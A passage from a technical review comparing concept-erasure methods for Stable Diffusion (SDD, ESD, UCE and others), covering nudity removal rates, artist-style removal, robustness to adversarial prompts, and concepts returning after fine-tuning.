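| Original model | 74.18% | 32.14% | 65.77% |
| Negative prompt | 30.68% → 5.14% | 3.86% → 4.76% | 45.79% → 24.65% |
| SLD strong | 58.08% → 42.98% | 9.84% → 15.58% | 46.14% → 29.56% |
| UCE | 32.30% → 14.76% | 7.36% → 9.32% | 61.80% → 53.27% |
| ESD-x, η = 3 | 14.32% → 4.18% | 2.98% → 3.30% | 51.17% → 34.35% |
| ESD-u, η = 3 | 4.44% → 0.80% | 0.48% → 0.46% | – |
| SDD | 2.78% → 0.28% | 0.60% → 0.32% | 30.84% → 23.36% |

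With HFI, NudeNet's classifier flagged 14 of SDD's 5,000 images, or 0.28%. When the team made the token from randomly chosen images instead of highly rated ones, the rate rose by 1.74 points to about 2.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human judgement, and replacing the word with a token achieved relatively little by itself.

For several other methods, HFI lowered the classifier's rate but slightly raised the number of images with exposed parts. That may be because the rating scheme treated a suggestive picture of a clothed person the same as a nude. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that HFI also depends on the raters agreeing with one another. With written guidelines, the raters agreed moderately on nudity (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

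Bleeding proved much harder to remove. Even with HFI, Q16 flagged nearly a quarter of SDD's images, and a simple negative prompt with the same token did almost as well. Some of the flagged images may not show blood, since Q16 flags any disturbing content and the prompts cover many kinds. The team used Q16 because they knew of no open classifier for horrific images.

### Artists' styles

The evidence from 2023 consists of image grids. Kim and colleagues removed the styles of artists including Van Gogh, Thomas Kinkade and Kilian Eng, one at a time. In the grids, the chosen style disappeared while the others looked much the same.

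In 2024 the authors added a quantitative test. They used each model to generate 1,000 images per artist, showing 50 common objects in that artist's style, and used a version of CLIP to classify each image by which of ten artists it most resembled. For Van Gogh, 95.9% of the original model's images were matched to him. SDD reduced this to 20.6%, and HFI to 9.5%, about what random guessing would give. The authors also counted images that looked like photographs, since the model should still be able to produce paintings. With SDD alone, 25.5% of the images from Van Gogh prompts looked like photographs, and HFI reduced this to 5.1%.

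Removing Edward Hopper's style worked less well. SDD alone left 40.4% of the images recognisable as his and turned 41.1% into photographs. Adding HFI lowered these figures to 19.8% and 27.9%, but ESD-x and the negative prompt did better when they used the same token.

The LPIPS results also show that SDD without HFI was barely selective, though it looked more so in the 2023 grids. On average, it changed pictures in the target artist's style by 0.2760 and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.2341. With HFI, the second figure dropped to 0.1439. UCE, which had a list of 1,733 artists to keep, changed pictures in other artists' styles by only 0.0332, but two thirds of its Van Gogh images still matched his style.

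The team also asked ChatGPT to judge sample pictures, and it rated SDD with HFI best for all three artists tested. These ratings add little evidence, because ChatGPT praised the pictures for Leonid Afremov, a painter of vivid cityscapes, for being realistic, and realism is a fault under the measure that counts photographs.

### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers report the "body" test but label the results differently. A classifier flagged 74.18% of the original model's images, which the 2023 paper calls "nude" and the 2024 paper calls "NSFW". The 2024 paper uses "nude" only for the 32.14% of images in which a detector found exposed body parts, which is close to the 35% that Schramowski and colleagues had found with similar prompts. At least 42% of the original model's images were therefore labelled "nude" in 2023 although the detector found no exposed parts in them. Kim and colleagues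 defend the classifier because many such images are still sexually provocative. That is reasonable, but "nude" was the wrong name for what the classifier measured.

SDD's 1.68% from 2023 thus corresponds to 2.78% in 2024, not 0.60%. The rate rose even though the team reports that the new choice of steps removes concepts better. The cause is unclear because neither table shows how much results vary between training runs.

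The most important change from the first paper to the second is in ESD-u's rate, which fell from 43.30% to 4.44% at the same stated strength, η = 3. The figures for the original model and ESD-x are identical in both papers, so the test itself probably didn't change. Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The 2024 figure for ESD-u is more believable because it is closer to what Gandikota and colleagues found. In their tests, ESD-u at this strength removed 88% of nudity on I2P and worked better than ESD-x. The 2024 result implies a 94% reduction and also puts ESD-u ahead, while the 2023 result implies only 42% and puts ESD-x well ahead. A faulty training run in 2023 would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

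The new figure reduces SDD's lead over ESD-u from about 42 percentage points to less than two. ESD-u does slightly better on exposed parts, with 24 images against SDD's 30. SDD is still better at preservation, with an LPIPS of 0.1667 against 0.2249 for ESD-u, and better FID and CLIP scores.

The apparent improvement in quality from 2023, as measured by FID, did not reappear in the 2024 paper. There the original model scored 16.64, better than SDD's 17.36 and better than every other method that used the ordinary target word.

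The 2024 comparison does not include SLD max, the closest competitor in the 2023 single-concept test. The team instead used SLD's weaker "strong" setting, with "nudity" as its only target. SLD's rate of 58.08% is therefore weak evidence of how SDD compares with SLD max.

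## What independent tests found: adversarial prompts, side effects and later fine-tuning

Several groups outside KAIST have since tested SDD alongside other methods. Two of them tested it on nudity, and both found that it removed more than ESD and UCE did. Independent tests also found more damage to unrelated images than Kim and colleagues had reported, and showed that ordinary fine-tuning can restore removed concepts.

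### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

*Espresso* (Das, Duddu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods that change the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove concepts. It tested them on 11 concepts, including nudity, violence, cartoon characters and celebrities. An unmodified CLIP model compared each image with the removed concept and an acceptable alternative, such as "clean" for nudity. The score is the probability CLIP assigns to the removed concept, so lower is better. It is not the share of images that show nudity, and an image that fits neither description may score near 0.5.

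The table gives some of the scores for nudity. Sets A, B and C contain adversarial prompts. The test in the last column used the erased model's own weights.

| Method | Ordinary I2P prompts | Set A | Set B | Set C | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| UCE | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| SDD | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
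| Espresso (filter) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

SDD had the lowest score of the seven methods on the ordinary prompts and on all three adversarial sets. It also scored lowest for violence, with 0.55 on ordinary prompts and between 0.50 and 0.60 on adversarial ones. In a test with full access to the model, however, nudity came back completely, and the other ten concepts scored between 0.67 and 1.00.

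Oddly, SDD did better on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. This is partly because some of the adversarial prompts were weak. On set A, all seven methods had lower (better) scores than on ordinary prompts. But on set C, only SDD's score was lower.

One possible explanation is that SDD responds mainly to how closely a prompt resembles its target word. I2P prompts rarely mention nudity, and Das and colleagues attribute the poor scores of all the fine-tuning methods to this. If the text encoder places an adversarial prompt closer to "nudity", SDD may treat it much like an empty prompt. The resulting picture could show almost anything, and CLIP may well rate it closer to "clean" than to "nudity". In that case, the low score is partly due to images unrelated to the prompt.

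*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for other methods. UCE removed 26% of unsafe images on ordinary prompts and 46% on adversarial ones. The study did not test SDD. The "SelfD" among its 13 methods is a different method that Li and colleagues published in 2024.

The score of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence that SDD is robust. In Das and colleagues' formulas, sets A, B and C depend only on CLIP's text and image encoders, which SDD does not change, so those prompts did not test the weaknesses of the denoising network that SDD had trained. SDD scored 1.00 on the full-access test, which did test those weaknesses.

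Das and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, Espresso, a filter that checks finished images. Espresso makes the same kind of CLIP comparison as the score, so the score probably overstates its performance. But promoting Espresso gave them no obvious reason to favour either SDD or ESD over the other. A more relevant concern is that they list ten images of the concept as training data for SDD, which needs none. They say they used the original code, so the description may just be loose, but their version may also have differed from the published one.

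A second comparison used a more familiar measure. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Six-CD*, collected 4,518 prompts that lead to nudity, from I2P and three other sources, and counted images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts. After SDD, 11.2% as many images showed nudity as before. The figure was 14.9% for UCE and 17.9% for ESD. (The table's caption calls these the percentages removed. But the paper describes a method called Forget-Me-Not as weak on nudity and harm, and its figures are above 90%, so they must be the percentages that remained.)

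On the 1,539 prompts that produced nudity most reliably in the original model, SDD's figure fell to 4.2%, compared with 12.3% for UCE and 16.0% for ESD. This fits the idea that SDD works best when a prompt is close to the target word, although UCE and ESD also did slightly better on these prompts.

SDD's lead was larger on other kinds of harmful content, such as violence and hate. It left 24.8% of the harmful images, while ESD left 63.6% and UCE 77.6%. Only SEGA did better, and only slightly, at 23.7%. Ren and colleagues suggest that such broad concepts are hard to remove because so many different prompts lead to them, and a method that takes a few target words cannot cover them all.

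### Damage to other images

Das and colleagues also generated images from 200 everyday MS-COCO captions. They divided each model's CLIP score by a reference score, so 1 means no loss. UCE scored 0.96 or 0.97, whichever concept it had removed. SDD scored 0.86 after removing nudity, a loss of 14%, whereas Kim and colleagues had measured 3.5%.

Across the 11 concepts, SDD's scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 and averaged 0.80, while ESD scored 0.82 on every concept. The differences in SDD's scores don't correspond to any obvious difference in difficulty. For example, removing Brad Pitt gave 0.61 and removing Elon Musk gave 0.89. SDD's side effects may vary a good deal between training runs, which would not be surprising because its loss does nothing to protect other concepts.

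These figures need some caution because four of the seven methods, including ESD, have the same score for all 11 concepts, which is hard to believe of separately trained models. The ranking of UCE above SDD is easier to trust than the exact losses, since Kim and colleagues also found that UCE changed unrelated artists' styles far less.

SDD can also remove harmless parts of a scene when a prompt names a removed concept, which tests with MS-COCO captions miss. A user who asks for a removed character in an otherwise harmless scene would presumably still want the scene. Ren and colleagues removed Iron Man with SDD and then prompted the model for Iron Man watching fireworks by a lake at night. The resulting image lacked both Iron Man and the fireworks.

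To measure this, Ren and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without it. They generated images from the first prompt in each pair and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the second. For every method they tested, these scores were lower than the scores for entirely harmless prompts. Differences between the two sets of prompts could have caused the gap, but the pattern held when they used the harmless halves of the pairs as the comparison.

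### Harmless fine-tuning brings concepts back

People who download an image model often train it further to teach it a new subject or style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can bring back a removed concept when nobody is trying to restore it. They erased 100 celebrities, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) or the character Iron Man from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on related but harmless images, such as 250 pictures of ten other celebrities for the celebrity test, and pictures of things like bees, roses and lobsters for the object test.

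The table shows how often a classifier or a vision-language model recognised the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning. MACE combines a formula like UCE's with fine-tuning.

| Method | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | 0.000 → 0.100 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.100 → 0.267 |
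| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.000 → 0.000 |

The classifier still recognised more than half of SDD's celebrity portraits before any further training, so the celebrity result partly reflects incomplete removal. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the starting figure was even higher, at 0.804. The objects are a cleaner test because SDD had removed them completely. After fine-tuning, they reappeared in more than a third of the images, which is a serious failure but a much smaller one than ESD's.

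The token limit may explain why SDD did so badly with the celebrities. SDD joins all its target concepts into one prompt, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, so most of a list of 100 names would not fit. Ren and colleagues give this explanation for why negative prompts and SLD fail on long lists, but nobody has tested it for SDD.

In a few cases, fine-tuned models also drew an erased object that the prompt hadn't asked for, such as a car in response to a prompt for an aeroplane. For SDD, this happened in about 0.5% of 2,000 prompts after the removal of three objects and 0.8% after five. These were the highest rates among the seven methods, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

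UCE's resistance is remarkable because Suriyakumar and colleagues tested it more harshly. They fine-tuned most of the models with LoRA, a common technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. UCE's erased concepts did not return under LoRA, so they retrained all of its weights. They conjecture that UCE's erasure lasts because its formula maps the erased name directly onto a more general concept. The location of the edit can't fully explain this, because the erased celebrities also did not return when the researchers retrained only the cross-attention layers, which UCE had edited. SDD edits those layers too, but it may change the weights so little that later training has little to undo. Nobody has tested this.

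In a test on unsafe content, UCE's score rose only from 0.649 to 0.670 after fine-tuning. This small rise is weak evidence of stability, because UCE had removed little to begin with and the model still produced harmful images for about two thirds of the prompts.

### Why erased concepts return

Suriyakumar and colleagues also studied the problem in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model is a single matrix W that predicts the noise ε in a noisy image x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε. A set of directions C in the space of images represents the erased concept. Perfect erasure means W is zero along C, so the model predicts no noise there.

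Real noise has a component in every direction, including those in C, so the erased model makes errors there even on images that have nothing to do with the concept. Further training reduces its errors, and one way to do so is to restore W along C. The paper gives a lower limit for this pull:

‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

Here ∇L is the gradient of the training loss, P_C keeps only the part of it in C, and γ measures how much the directions of the fine-tuning gradients overlap with C.

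A small pull can still move the weights a long way. The size of the best single training step along C is at least proportional to

√(1 − α_t) · √γ / (α_t · λ + 1 − α_t)

where λ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images along C. Suppose α_t is 0.9. If λ is 2, the denominator is 1.9, and if λ is 0.1, it is 0.19, so the limit is ten times as high. When the new images vary little in the erased directions, the loss is nearly flat there, and training can change the weights considerably before anything stops it.

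The paper's formula supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the directions overlap at all. γ is defined by the smallest overlap, so it is zero if even one fine-tuning direction is at right angles to C, and the limit then does not guarantee any resurgence. The simple model also has no prompts or cross-attention. It makes resurgence from unrelated images easier to understand, but it can't explain why SDD, ESD and UCE differ.

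One proposed remedy is to prepare the model for later fine-tuning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second objective to four existing erasure methods, including SDD. During training, the program repeatedly simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the removed concept, then adjusts the weights so that relearning is slower and damages related harmless concepts. If this works as intended, someone who tries to teach the model nudity again will also ruin its ability to draw skin. The damage is meant to deter deliberate misuse, but honest users could trigger it by accident.

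### The removal that left no usable model

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried to remove hate, self-harm, violence and harassment together. SDD left both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 unable to produce usable images of anything, so the team left it out of the test. Kim and colleagues' own model, by contrast, still followed everyday captions after they removed 20 concepts, including hate, harassment and violence.

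The number of concepts is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Other explanations are conjecture, but the most likely is that training ran too long or at too high a learning rate, since only the training settings keep SDD from producing a model that ignores every prompt. The failure occurred on two versions of Stable Diffusion, which also suggests that the settings caused it rather than one unlucky run.

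Another possibility is that the team kept the student, which suffers more from overtraining, instead of the teacher. Someone who reimplemented SDD from its loss alone could easily leave the teacher out. How the team put the four concepts into the prompt may also have mattered, since Kim and colleagues generated each latent from only one concept.

Other fine-tuning methods are sensitive to their settings too. When Chen and colleagues gave ESD-u a list of 14 target words, it removed only 5% of unsafe images, although Gandikota and colleagues had removed 88% of nudity with it. Without a test on unrelated prompts, an operator could more easily miss a partial loss, like the one Das and colleagues measured after removing Brad Pitt, than a complete failure.

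### Methods trained against adversarial prompts

Some newer methods include adversarial prompts in their training, so that the model learns to resist them. AdvUnlearn does this while fine-tuning the text encoder. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it removed 71% of unsafe images on ordinary prompts and 94% on adversarial ones. They call it the most robust method, although SLD at its maximum setting removed 96% in their table. AdvUnlearn has the advantage that users can't simply switch it off, but it took the longest to train of the fine-tuning methods.

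In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared another such method, Receler, with ESD and UCE, but did not test SDD. They removed ten everyday concepts, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how often an object detector still found them. They tried written prompts, learned embeddings (vectors that stand in for a word) and inverted latents (noisy latents recovered from existing pictures).

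| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embeddings, full access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latents, full access, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Adversarial training protected Receler almost completely against adversarial prompts and partly against learned embeddings, but not at all against inverted latents. SDD would probably fail that test too. The latent already contains the concept and the prompt is empty, so the model uses only its unconditional estimate, which SDD is not designed to change.

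Weng and colleagues propose a repair that finds the concept in the half-finished image and replaces that region with fresh noise. With inverted latents and full access, this cut the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. But, like SLD, it runs during generation and is easy to bypass.

### Do the results carry over to newer generators?

Nearly all of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *Haste Makes Waste?* tested ESD, UCE and other methods, though not SDD, on the newer FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It used 1,000 explicit prompts and measured the share of images that NudeNet flagged. On FLUX Dev, ESD reduced this share from 25.6% to 5.7%, while UCE only reduced it to 21.1%. A method's success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work on newer models.

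Erasure worked less well on versions that produce an image in one to four steps instead of dozens. ESD left 8.2% of images flagged on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 15.0% on its fast version, Turbo. The paper traces part of the problem to guidance. Developers train some fast models to reproduce the result of CFG directly, which changes the conditional estimate and, indirectly, the unconditional one. The difference between the two then no longer points in the direction ESD needs. In Turbo, its average cosine similarity to the direction in the full model was only 0.30 (1 would mean the same direction).

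This would affect SDD differently, because SDD uses the unconditional estimate as its target rather than pushing along that direction. Fast models are not trained directly on that estimate, and if it is poor, SDD would teach the model to match it. SDD's independence from the guidance scale would also matter less, because users run these models without CFG. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 process text and image together in joint attention layers, so anyone adapting SDD would first have to decide which weights to train in place of the cross-attention layers.

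The same paper introduces DICE, an erasure method for fast models that keeps the edited model close to a frozen copy of the original. On Turbo, DICE left 3.2% of images flagged. When the researchers replaced the frozen copy with the usual training target for such models, the figure rose to 12.5% and image quality fell. Adversarial prompts still produced nudity with DICE in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and the attack.
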